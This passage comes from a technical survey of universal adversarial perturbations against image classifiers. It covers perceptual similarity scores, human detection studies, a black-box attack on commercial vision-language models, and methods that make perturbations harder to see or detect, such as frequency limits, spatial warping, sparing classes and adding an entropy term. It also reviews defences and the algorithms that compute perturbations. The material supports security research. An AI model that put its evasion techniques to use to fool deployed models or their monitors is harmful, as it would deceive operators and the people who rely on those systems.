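Here m and m′ are the two images' mean brightness, s and s′ are their standard deviations, and c is their covariance. The small constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ prevent division by values near zero. The last factor is high when light and dark pixels fall in the same places in both images. Identical images score 1. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

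SSIM failed the same test as the norms. For the panda image, the values of 1 − SSIM at which people noticed FGSM noise were distributed differently from those at which they noticed a change to the whole picture.

An attacker can also exploit visible changes that a similarity score fails to penalise. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) modified a standard per-input attack to change the label while minimising a chosen measure of visible difference. All versions fooled the classifier on every image. In the paper's examples, minimising the peak signal-to-noise penalty, a logarithmic form of the ℓ2 norm, left obvious noise. Using SSIM instead left fainter noise, much of it along the picture's four borders. A score that works well on compressed photographs may therefore be unreliable for images that an attacker has optimised against it.

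Wang, Wu and colleagues preferred a version that used Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which measures the distance between images using a neural network's internal features. This version changed the pixels much more, and some of the changes resembled a change in lighting. Their evidence that the changes were invisible was again a set of example pictures, but other researchers have tested LPIPS on people.

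To compute LPIPS, a program gives both images to an image classifier and records the activations in several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of activations to length 1. It then divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins everything into one long list φ(x). In the simplest version, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

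The original version also has weights learned from human judgements. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used the simple version and checked it against about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then decided whether the two were the same. They called identical images different 4.1% of the time.

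The pairs covered seven kinds of per-input attack, including spatial distortion and recolouring, at three budgets each. Average LPIPS distance computed from the features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even the features of an untrained network gave a better correlation than the ℓ2 norm.

Sen and colleagues, by contrast, had rejected a distance based on network features. In the macaw photograph, the median feature distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for random red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise. A large gap is expected because PGD noise is designed to move a network's features a long way before a person sees much change.

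The two results are compatible. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of one network, while LPIPS combines scaled features from several layers. Their test also required different changes to the same photograph to become noticeable at the same distance. Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages for each attack and budget, and averages can line up well even when the distance is badly wrong for individual pictures. LPIPS is the better supported of the two scores for comparing attacks as a whole, but the evidence for using it to certify that nobody will notice the perturbation in a particular image is much weaker.

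### When people know what to look for

A more direct approach is to show people perturbed images and ask them to find the perturbations. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for M-Attack-V2, a per-input attack that alters a picture so that commercial vision-language models describe something else. Each participant labelled 25 perturbed and 25 clean images, shown in random order. The results are averages over ten groups of users. The perturbation budgets are ℓ∞ limits on a scale of 0 to 255.

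| | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images that people called perturbed | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean images that people called perturbed | 2% | 6.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 70% | 60% |

Halving the perturbation budget brought participants' accuracy closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants missed 58% of the perturbed images at ε = 16, even though they were looking for perturbations. But participants were also cautious at that budget. They raised few false alarms, and about 95% of the images they called perturbed were.

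A more suspicious person with equally good eyesight would catch more perturbed images but also wrongly flag more clean ones. Signal detection theory measures how well people can tell the images apart separately from how readily they say "perturbed". Under its standard model, a person with the same ability who missed perturbed images and flagged clean ones at equal rates would catch about 82% of the perturbed images at ε = 16 and 67% at ε = 8. The 42% is a poor estimate of what a vigilant reviewer would catch. An unsuspecting person scrolling past would presumably catch fewer.

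Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at the same ℓ∞ budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from the first version of M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. All 40 images were perturbed, so these percentages measure relative visibility, not detection rates. They show that attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can differ widely in visibility. The ℓ2 norm would not have predicted the ranking either, because SSA-CWA perturbations had a slightly larger average ℓ2 norm than those of AnyAttack but were picked less often.

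These results don't carry over directly to universal attacks. M-Attack-V2 computes a new perturbation for every picture, and participants saw each one once. Someone who reviews many images with the same UAP would see the same pattern repeatedly and could learn to recognise it, and detection software could exploit the same repetition. An equivalent study would add one perturbation v to a series of pictures and record whether people get better at spotting it. The twelve photographs that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues printed can't replace such a study.

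### Why a fixed pattern is harder to hide

How easily people notice a change depends on what surrounds it. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) describes models of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can see at a given place in an image. These models account for local brightness and for masking, in which strong detail hides weaker detail. Noise of a few brightness levels may disappear in fur or foliage but stand out against a clear sky.

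A per-input attacker can use such a model to decide where to put the change, but a universal attacker cannot, because the same part of the pattern may cover foliage in one picture and sky in the next.

A simple brightness formula in *GreedyFool* (2020), a per-input attack, gives an idea of the cost. If b is the highest brightness in the three-by-three block around a pixel, the just-noticeable difference is

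- 17 × (1 − √(b/127)) + 3 for b up to 127
- 3 × (b − 127)/128 + 3 for brighter areas

The threshold is 20 levels in black areas, falls to 3 in mid-grey and rises to 6 in white. A change of 10 levels, the usual ℓ∞ budget, stays below the threshold only where the background brightness b is under about 44. A per-input attacker can make large changes in dark areas and tiny ones elsewhere. A universal attacker doesn't know where the dark areas will be, so the perturbation v would have to stay below 3 levels everywhere to go unnoticed on every image. The formula leaves out masking by texture, which allows larger changes in textured areas, but a universal attacker doesn't know where those will be either.

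An average SSIM score can hide the fact that a perturbation may be obvious on some images. For example, a patch of foliage might have a brightness standard deviation of 40, and a patch of sky a standard deviation of 2. If the same pattern, unrelated to the content, raises half the values in each patch by 10 and lowers the other half by 10, SSIM with the usual constants is about 0.97 for the foliage and 0.40 for the sky. If 80 of 100 test images resemble the foliage and 20 resemble the sky, the average is 0.86. A reader could mistake that for a modest loss of quality on every image, although the pattern may be obvious on one in five.

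A UAP v can have a good average SSIM or LPIPS even if people notice it on many images. The fooling ratio counts images, and imperceptibility could be measured the same way, as the share of images on which people notice v.

### Patterns in frequencies that people see poorly

*DASH* (2025) lists per-input attacks that take perception into account by penalising coarse changes, discarding fine detail that people cannot see, or limiting the difference in perceived colour. Some of these ideas also work for a universal attacker because they depend more on general properties of human vision than on the individual picture.

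Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, used the fact that people are less sensitive to very fine patterns than to coarser ones. They divided the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applied the discrete cosine transform, which expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to very fine detail. In place of the single condition ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε, they set 64 conditions:

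|Vₖ| ≤ λ × tₖ, for each frequency k

Vₖ is the strength of frequency k in a block of the perturbation, tₖ is the just-noticeable difference for that frequency, and λ is a multiplier that the attacker chooses. The limits in the experiments ranged from about 6 for a fairly coarse pattern, which was the most visible, to 69 for the finest, so an attacker could make the finest pattern about eleven times as strong as the most visible one.

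Deng and Karam computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images and measured fooling ratios on 50,000 others. Perturbations limited to middle frequencies had a fooling ratio 0.7 percentage points higher than an ordinary UAP with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and those limited to middle and high frequencies reached 91.7%. They judged visibility from example pictures. Low frequencies caused patches of false colour, while middle and high frequencies produced fine textures visible mainly in close-ups. Perturbations allowed to use all frequencies were about as visible as an ordinary UAP.

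The high success rate fits the explanation in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, where Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) attribute the success of UAPs to neural networks' strong sensitivity to high-frequency content. They also built a "high-pass" UAP, which keeps only the finer patterns, and describe it as less visible to the human eye. If they are right, the frequencies that people see worst are among the most useful to an attacker, who therefore gives up less success for stealth than a norm budget suggests.

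However, these perturbations may be visible. Deng and Karam set λ to 2, so their limits are twice the thresholds of their own model of vision. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) applies the same kind of thresholds to classifiers of materials and surfaces, but relaxes the high-frequency limits beyond the just-noticeable difference because this made the attack more effective. The paper justifies this by saying that imperceptibility did not suffer severely, which is a weaker claim than saying that people see nothing.

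The thresholds also assume a viewer 60 centimetres from a screen with 80 pixels per inch. Zooming in makes fine detail coarser, and the eye is more sensitive to coarser detail.

Frequency limits can still leave the perturbation noticeable in smooth areas, such as a clear sky. Deng and Karam used one set of limits for all images, based on a mid-range brightness. Their method makes the pattern harder to see overall, but the same pattern still covers both smooth and textured areas.

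### Bending the picture instead of adding noise

Spatial distortion deals with smooth areas in a different way. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, introduced GUAP, which can move the contents of a picture slightly, add noise to it, or do both. The altered image is

x′ = W(x) + v

where W applies a fixed field of small displacements, the same for every image, and v is ordinary universal noise. Most displacements are a fraction of a pixel, so the program computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones.

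Suppose the displacement at some pixel is a tenth of a pixel to the right. If that pixel's brightness is 200 and its right-hand neighbour's is 100, the new value is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190. If both are 200, the new value is still 200. A fixed displacement therefore has no effect in a uniform area and its largest effect at sharp edges, where existing detail can hide it. The attacker doesn't have to know the picture in advance to get this benefit. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), which includes a run of GUAP on small pictures of clothing, reports that the spatial changes fell mostly where neighbouring pixels differed sharply.

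Norm budgets cannot describe spatial distortion. At a boundary between black and white, displacing a pixel by a tenth of its width changes a value by about 25 levels, well over an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues therefore gave the distortion its own budget, which limits how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ. They set it to 0.1, which they interpret as moving about 10% of a pixel's value to a neighbouring pixel. The limit applies to the root mean square over the whole image, so individual differences can be larger.

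GUAP had success rates of up to 99.24% on ImageNet and 90.9% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues report improvements of over 19% and 15% on the best earlier universal attacks. These are the highest figures across the networks they tested. An attacker who combines distortion with noise also has a separate budget for each, so part of the improvement may come from a larger overall change. The success rates alone do not show that GUAP is harder to see than an equally effective additive UAP.

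The evidence on visibility again consists of example pictures. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues show six images at increasing levels of distortion. Three look almost unchanged even at high levels. In the other three, the distortion becomes visible above a budget of 0.1 because straight lines turn into curves. They argue that this matters little in nature, where few things are straight.

That defence is weaker for pictures of buildings, roads or printed text. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, also attacks models that label every pixel in Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. These scenes are full of kerbs, poles and window frames, where a displacement field that would pass unnoticed on a bird or a tree could be much easier to see, just as additive noise is easier to see against the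 sky.

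## Can a defender detect or resist a reused perturbation?

Even if people cannot see a universal perturbation, software may be able to detect it, because the attacker adds the same v every time. The repetition can show up in the labels the model returns and the images it receives. It also gives a defender a specific perturbation to train the model against.

### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of how the perturbation changed GoogLeNet's labels for ImageNet images. An arrow runs from class i to class j if the network labelled most perturbed images of class i as j. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows pointed to a single label. The algorithm had not targeted these dominant labels. The researchers suspect that the labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many images.

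An operator who counts labels could notice a reused perturbation if it sends many images to the same label. One of the noise patterns that Co and colleagues tested caused about 23% of all images to be labelled "window screen". If 1,000 classes are equally common, a classifier should return that label about 10 times in 10,000 images. If the attacker perturbs one image in a hundred, the count rises to about 33, while chance alone usually moves it by about three. An attacker who perturbs one image in a thousand adds only two or three, which the operator would probably miss. Real traffic is also less evenly spread across classes than a benchmark, and an online marketplace may receive more images of window screens every spring.

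### Attacking some classes and sparing the rest

An attacker who worries about the outputs can try to limit the damage to a few classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, call the result a class-discriminative universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker still adds v to every image, within the usual budget, but wants two conditions to hold:

- f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most x in the attacked classes
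- f(x + v) = f(x) for most x in the spared classes

Computing the perturbation v only from images of the attacked classes does not confine the damage to those classes. Zhang and colleagues tried this on five classes of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy fell by 63.2 percentage points on those five and by 53.7 points on the other 95.

They therefore gave each group its own loss term and minimised the weighted sum

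α × L(attacked) + β × L(spared)

Half of each training batch comes from the attacked classes and half from the spared ones, since a random batch would contain 19 spared images for every attacked one. The spared term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards the network for keeping its original label. The attacked term is the margin by which the score of the original label exceeds the highest other score, with a minimum of zero. Once an image has changed label, its margin is zero and it no longer influences v. Cross-entropy has no such stopping point when the attacker tries to increase it, so the attacked images can dominate the computation, as the results for CIFAR-100 show:

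| Loss for attacked classes | Loss for spared classes | Accuracy drop, attacked | Accuracy drop, spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | None | 63.2 points | 53.7 points |
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 60.4 points | 50.5 points |
| Margin | Cross-entropy | 48.8 points | 17.3 points |

Sparing the 95 classes therefore lost the attacker about 14 points on the five attacked classes. Raising β would spare the 95 further but lose more points on the five. The separation between attacked and spared classes was best with up to 10 attacked classes or more than 90.

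On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues attacked groups of three classes in four networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 15 instead of the usual 10. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 12.9 to 20.4 points. Separation was best for aircraft on ResNet-152, where accuracy fell from 86.0% to 7.3% on the three attacked classes and from 78.3% to 62.2% on the rest. Space objects on VGG-16 showed hardly any separation, with drops of 20.0 and 18.5 points.

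Even in the best case, the network lost about a fifth of its correct answers on classes that the attacker wanted to leave alone. That drop is much less conspicuous than the effect of a perturbation that attacks every class, but an operator who regularly tests the system on images with known labels would notice it at once, while one who has only the model's outputs might not. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the errors on spared classes are concentrated in a few dominant labels, which an operator could count without knowing the true labels.

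### Averaging away the pictures

An attacker who keeps the outputs plausible still has to add the same perturbation v to every input. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a defender has n images that all carry the perturbation v, and knows the average brightness of clean images at each pixel. Averaging the n images and subtracting the known clean average leaves v plus noise from the differences between the pictures. If brightness at a pixel varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60, this noise has a standard deviation of 60/√n.

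If v changes each value by 10 levels, up or down, the noise of 60 in a single image hides it completely. Averaging 36 images reduces the noise to 10, as large as the perturbation. Averaging 900 reduces it to 2, so v is five times as large as the noise and the defender can recover nearly every value. A per-input attacker avoids this problem because perturbations that differ from image to image largely cancel in the average.

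The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent pictures.** Nine hundred consecutive frames from a parked car show nearly the same scene, and averaging them removes very little.
- **No clipping.** A pixel that is already black cannot get 10 levels darker, so the average shift there is smaller than v.
- **Alignment.** The perturbation has to land on the same pixels each time, without shifts or resizing.
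- **A known mean.** If the defender estimates the mean from only 900 clean images, the noise rises from 2 to about 2.8.
- **Only perturbed images.** If one image in ten carries v, the average contains v/10, and the defender needs 90,000 images for the same clarity.

The last assumption matters most in practice, because a defender who could already pick out the perturbed images would not need the average. The attacker can also rotate between several perturbations. Perturbations for the same network can be nearly perpendicular, in which case the average of five has a typical size of about 10/√5, or 4.5 levels per value. The defender can still detect the attack, but needs about five times as many images and recovers only a mixture of the perturbations.

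### Detectors and rectifiers

Published detectors usually classify one image at a time, so they have to detect an unseen perturbation. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) suggests that regularities in perturbations might help with detection, but notes that many universal perturbations for the same network have little in common.

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built what they describe as the first dedicated defence. It consists of a rectifier and a detector, and leaves the classifier unchanged. The rectifier is a small network in front of the classifier that takes an image and returns a cleaned version. Akhtar and colleagues trained it so that the classifier's label for the cleaned image matched its label for the original, unperturbed one. The detector subtracts the cleaned image from the input, applies the discrete cosine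 transform to the difference, and passes the resulting frequency strengths to a simple classifier that labels the input "perturbed" or "clean". If the label is "perturbed", the main classifier receives the cleaned image. Otherwise, it receives the input itself.

False alarms do little harm in this design. Cleaning unperturbed images lowers accuracy by only one or two percent, so a false alarm rarely changes the label. False alarms would do much more harm in a system that rejected every suspicious image.

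Training needs many perturbations, which are slow to compute. For each of three networks and two norms, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 perturbations with fooling ratios of at least 80%. They trained on 20 of these and on synthetic perturbations made by mixing the 20 at random, for a total of 250. They tested with the other five on 10,000 new images, half of them perturbed.

The detector was right on 81.2% to 98.6% of images. Its rates were lowest when it was trained on ℓ2 perturbations and tested on ℓ∞ perturbations for GoogLeNet, which had a smaller Euclidean length than those for the other two networks. The main measure of the defence, the "defence rate", reached 97.5%. It is the accuracy on the test images as a share of the accuracy on clean images. Because half of the test images were clean, an undefended GoogLeNet would have scored about 60%. Lower figures, such as 73.8% for a defence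 trained on GoogLeNet's perturbations and tested on CaffeNet's, are better compared with this baseline than with zero.

The attacker computed all these perturbations on the classifier alone. Akhtar and colleagues recommend keeping the rectifier and detector secret. They concede that an attacker who has the rectifier could compute stronger perturbations against the rectifier and classifier together, because gradients pass through both, but they expect the detector to catch these more easily. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) object that this defence assumes the attacker does not know about it. They make the same objection to an earlier proposal that uses additional "shadow" classifiers to reject perturbed images.

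A later experiment suggests how easily an attacker can erase a detectable signal. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* measures the entropy of a network's layers. The method converts a layer's activations into numbers pₖ that add up to 1 and computes

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy (H) is low when a few activations dominate and high when many contribute. In the last pooling layer of ResNet-50, clean images had an entropy of 7.1, while images with a targeted UAP had 5.62. A defender could try to detect the attack from this gap. But adding an entropy term to the attacker's objective raised the perturbed images' entropy to 7.07, which would leave very little gap to detect, and reduced targeted success only from 76.4% to 75.9%.

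Other defences act inside the network rather than on its input. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) starts with the network's filters, which compute weighted sums over small areas of the image. The noise that a perturbation causes in a filter's output cannot exceed the sum of the filter's absolute weights times the norm of the perturbation at its input, so filters with large weights are the most exposed.

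To test this, Borkar and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs and then cancelled the noise in the most exposed half of the first layer's filters:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Noise cancelled in half the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

Cancelling the noise exactly requires the clean image, which a real defender does not have. Borkar and colleagues instead train small repair units, in at most six layers, to restore the exposed activations from their perturbed values. They report that this restored over 10% more accuracy than earlier defences. Units trained on perturbations from the 2016 algorithm also worked against those from other algorithms. This is useful evidence that the defence generalises, but an attacker who computes v on the repaired network is a harder test.

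### Training on a fixed pool of perturbations

A defender can also try to change the classifier so that few effective perturbations exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2016 with the network VGG-F. They computed ten perturbations for the network and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten at random to about half of the images. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network.

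The fooling ratio fell from 93.7% to 76.2% after the first round. A second round, with ten new perturbations and five more passes, raised it to 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on the first.

Mummadi and colleagues suggest that such a network overfits to the pool of ten perturbations. It learns to ignore them, but many others exist that barely overlap with them, and the attacker only has to find one. A defence therefore also needs to be tested against newly computed perturbations. If Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reused the ten old ones, the network would probably have looked much safer than it was.

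### Shared, universal and class-wise training

To avoid a fixed pool, the defender can compute perturbations during training, against the network as it currently stands. This is adversarial training, and most versions use per-input perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues show how it relates to universal attacks by comparing three kinds of expected loss, where y is the correct label and E is an average over inputs:

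- Clean: E[ loss(f(x), y) ]
- Universal: the maximum over v of E[ loss(f(x + v), y) ]
- Per-input: E[ the maximum over v of loss(f(x + v), y) ]

In both maxima, v must stay within the budget ε. The universal loss is at least as large as the clean loss, because v = 0 is always allowed. The per-input loss is at least as large as the universal loss, because a per-input attacker can choose the same v for every image. Training that reduces the per-input loss therefore also limits what a universal attacker can do. Mummadi and colleagues found that this training, which defends against a stronger attacker than a universal one, gives strong protection against UAPs but considerably reduces performance on clean images.

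Training directly on the universal loss would be a closer fit, but it is impractical because a good UAP takes many images and steps to compute, and the network changes after every batch. As a compromise, Mummadi and colleagues propose shared adversarial training, which divides each batch into groups of s images, called heaps, and computes one perturbation per heap. With a batch of 128 and s = 8, the program computes 16 perturbations, each of which has to work on eight images. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. Doubling s can only lower the loss on these shared perturbations or leave it unchanged, but the loss never falls below the universal loss, so larger heaps give a tighter upper bound on the universal loss. Shared adversarial training takes almost the same amount of computation as ordinary adversarial training, because the program can process all heaps together.

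All the images in a heap share a single v, and cross-entropy has no upper limit, so v may cause extremely confident errors on a few images and none on the rest. Mummadi and colleagues capped the loss of each image at the value it reaches when the network gives the correct class a probability of 20%, which resembles the margin in CD-UAP. Pushing an image beyond that point doesn't increase the loss, so v has to fool more images to increase it further.

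Robustness can be measured as the smallest budget ε at which a perturbation causes a set rate of errors. By this measure, shared training raised robustness about threefold for image classification on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and fivefold for labelling every pixel of street scenes. Accuracy fell by no more than 5%. UAPs still existed for the hardened networks, but they were clearly visible and contained recognisable patterns from the scenes the attacker was aiming for. The defence therefore forces the attacker to use visible perturbations, which helps only if somebody looks at the images.

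Shared training takes about 20 times as much computation as normal training, according to the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Universal adversarial training, a method by Shafahi and colleagues, takes much less. It keeps a single perturbation and updates it together with the network's parameters, instead of computing new ones for each batch. Mummadi and colleagues doubt whether a perturbation that changes only a little at each step can adapt as fast as the network changes. If it can't, the network trains against an outdated attack, much as it does with a precomputed pool.

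*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) extends this method by keeping one perturbation for each class, so an image of a dog receives the perturbation for dogs during training. A defender can do this because the training data are labelled, whereas a universal attacker could not use such a set without knowing the true class of each input. The paper argues that a more diverse set of perturbations makes the network more robust. According to the survey, the method improves robustness by a large margin and spreads it more evenly, since an ordinary UAP harms some classes more than others. The survey shares several authors with the class-wise paper, so its assessment is not independent.

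### Repairing a finished model

*Democratic Training* (2025) uses the entropy measure described above to defend a downloaded model when the defender has too little data to train from scratch. It attributes the low entropy to a few strong features from the UAP crowding out those of the picture. The defender takes clean images equal to at most 5% of the training set, alters each one to lower the entropy in a late layer, and then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. The procedure never computes a UAP and does not require knowing which label an attacker might choose. It took 19 minutes per model on average.

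The paper compares the method with several others. The figures below are averages over six or seven networks. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. DensePure removes noise from several copies of each input and takes a majority vote.

| Defence | Accuracy on perturbed images | Targeted success rate | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
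| None | 12.6% | 79.4% | n/a |
| Fine-tuning on ten known UAPs | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0.0 points |
| Untargeted adversarial fine-tuning | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 46.8% | 1.1% | −2.2 points |
| DensePure | 80.2% | 1.0% | −12.1 points |
| Democratic Training | 69.3% | 2.8% | about −2 points |

The two highest accuracies on perturbed images came with a drop of more than ten points on clean images. A defense can also keep the targeted success rate low and still leave many images misclassified. With selective feature regeneration, perturbed images almost never received the label the attacker chose, but more than half still received a wrong one. Adversarial fine-tuning did poorly, but this is weak evidence about full adversarial training, because the comparison limited fine-tuning to the same small dataset and number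 of attack steps as Democratic Training.

The 2.8% comes from perturbations computed before the repair. When the attacker had full access to the repaired networks and computed new perturbations, targeted success averaged 23.6% over six networks, ranging from 5.8% for GoogLeNet to 40.9% for ShuffleNetV2, which was trained on a smaller set of photographs. Accuracy on the perturbed images was 48.6%. The paper calls the new success rates very low, which is fair for GoogLeNet but not for ShuffleNetV2. The repair still makes the attack considerably harder, since the original success rates on these networks were mostly between 70% and 100%.

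Democratic Training is also less effective against untargeted perturbations. Those computed before the repair had an average fooling ratio of 90.7% on the original networks and 30.0% on the repaired ones, though the ratio on the repaired VGG-19 was 55.9%. This is probably because untargeted perturbations did not clearly lower the entropy, which is the effect the training imitated. The tests used only convolutional image classifiers, and the paper leaves transformers and language models to future work.

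## Why does a perturbation computed on some images fool others?

An attacker computes the perturbation v from a sample of images but needs it to work on the whole distribution μ. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, v has 150,528 adjustable values, far more than the number of images in most samples. It might therefore overfit, exploiting peculiarities of the sample and having little effect on other images. The attacker can measure overfitting as the gap between the fooling ratio on the images used to compute v and the ratio on new ones.

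In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations fooled networks about as often on unseen images as on the images used to compute them. They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class. GoogLeNet's fooling ratio was 80.8% on those photographs and 78.9% on 50,000 unseen ones. Across six networks and both norms, the largest gap was 2.4 percentage points, and in three of the twelve cases the ratio was slightly higher on the unseen images.

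### Building a perturbation one image at a time

The 2016 algorithm works through the sample as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If v already changes its label, go on to the next one.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r for which f(x + v + r) ≠ f(x).
4. Replace v with v + r and project the result back into the budget ε.
5. After each pass through the sample, measure the fooling ratio on it. Stop if the ratio has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass.

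For the per-input attack in step 3, the researchers used DeepFool, which treats the nearby decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) as flat. The projection in step 4 depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, a value of 9 in v that receives a push of 3 becomes 10 instead of 12. Under an ℓ2 budget, the algorithm shrinks the whole of v if it is too long.

Step 3 does not ensure that v still fools the images it already fooled, so a change made for one image can undo the effect on another. The algorithm therefore makes several passes, and it may never reach its target. No step uses unseen images, so v's success on them is a by-product.

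Another inefficiency is that the smallest push for an image may point away from v and make it shorter. For two vectors a and b at an angle θ,

‖a + b‖₂² = ‖a‖₂² + ‖b‖₂² + 2 ‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂ cos θ

Two pushes of length 1 add up to a length of 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 at right angles and 0.52 at 150 degrees. In *Fast-UAP*, Dai and Shu (2019) therefore looked for the push closest in direction to v, even if a shorter one would change the label. Because v already combines the pushes for earlier images, this favours directions that work for several images at once. In tests on seven networks, their method needed less time and fewer images than the 2016 algorithm, and they report an average 9% increase in the fooling rate.

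### Following the average gradient

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, dropped the separate attack on each image and maximised the average loss over all n images in the sample:

maximise (1/n) × Σ loss(f(x + v), y), subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label of x. The program takes a random batch of images, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to v, moves v in that direction and projects it back into the budget. Because the loss is averaged over the batch, changes to v that help with one image but hurt with others tend to cancel out. Shafahi and colleagues also capped the loss of each image, for the same reason as Mummadi and colleagues did in shared training.

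This method was 13 times as fast as the 2016 algorithm and reduced the accuracy of several ImageNet networks to below 20%. It is guaranteed to converge if the step size shrinks, but for a neural network this does not mean that v is the strongest perturbation possible. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8, plain gradient descent reduced accuracy on the test images from 95.2% to 42.6%, while three common variants reduced it to between 13.1% and 13.8%. A weak result on unseen images can therefore reflect a poor optimiser as well as overfitting.

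*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, a 2023 paper on improving success on unseen images, starts from the same objective and capped loss. Zhang, Benz and colleagues also worked in batches in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), but used a margin loss much like CD-UAP's. At an ℓ∞ budget of 10, their fooling ratio on VGG-19 was 95.0%, compared with 77.8% for the 2016 algorithm.

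### Disturbing an early layer

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) looked for the perturbation v that most disturbs the output of one hidden layer, without using labels or decision boundaries. They expected the disturbance to grow as it passed through the network and change the predicted label.

Let h(x) be the layer's output. For a small v, the change in that output is approximately

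h(x + v) − h(x) ≈ J(x) v

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly. The attacker then looks for the v that maximises

Σ ‖J(x) v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = ε

where the sum runs over the images in the sample and q sets how much weight the largest changes in the layer get. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the matrix made by stacking all the Jacobians.

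For 64 images and one layer of VGG-19, that matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoided storing it by using the power method, which only needs products of the matrix with a vector. The method multiplies a trial v by the matrix, multiplies the result by the transpose, rescales and repeats. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each round keeps only the signs of the result, so every entry of v ends up at +ε or −ε.

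With 64 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the best layer gave a fooling ratio of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50, measured on 50,000 images. The "more than 60%" in the paper's abstract applies only to VGG-19. Layers near the input usually worked best. Disturbing a layer more did not reliably change more labels, so the assumption that disturbing a layer leads to wrong labels is a heuristic. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, a 2024 follow-up, also limits how many values of v can be nonzero.

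### How many images are enough?

The results for VGG-19 at an ℓ∞ budget of 10 show how differently the methods use their data:

| Method | Images used | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vector | 16 | 56% |
| Singular vector | 64 | 60% |
| 2016 algorithm | 128 | about 20% |
| 2016 algorithm | 10,000 | 77.8% |
| Batch gradients, 2020 | Batches from the ImageNet training set | 95.0% |

The singular-vector method needs very few images but soon stops improving as more are added. In a comparison by Khrulkov and Oseledets, its fooling ratio levelled off at about 63%, while the 2016 algorithm's started low and kept rising. They estimate that the older algorithm needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

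A likely reason is that the singular-vector objective is less prone to overfitting. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures in any photograph, so 16 photographs may be enough to find the patterns that disturb them most. The location of the decision boundary varies much more from image to image, so an attacker who uses it needs more examples but can do better in the end. Mummadi and colleagues similarly remark that a universal version of projected gradient descent typically needs many images to generalise well.

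A perturbation that the 2016 algorithm computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. The fooling rate on the 500 images was presumably much higher, because the algorithm runs until it reaches its target rate on them.

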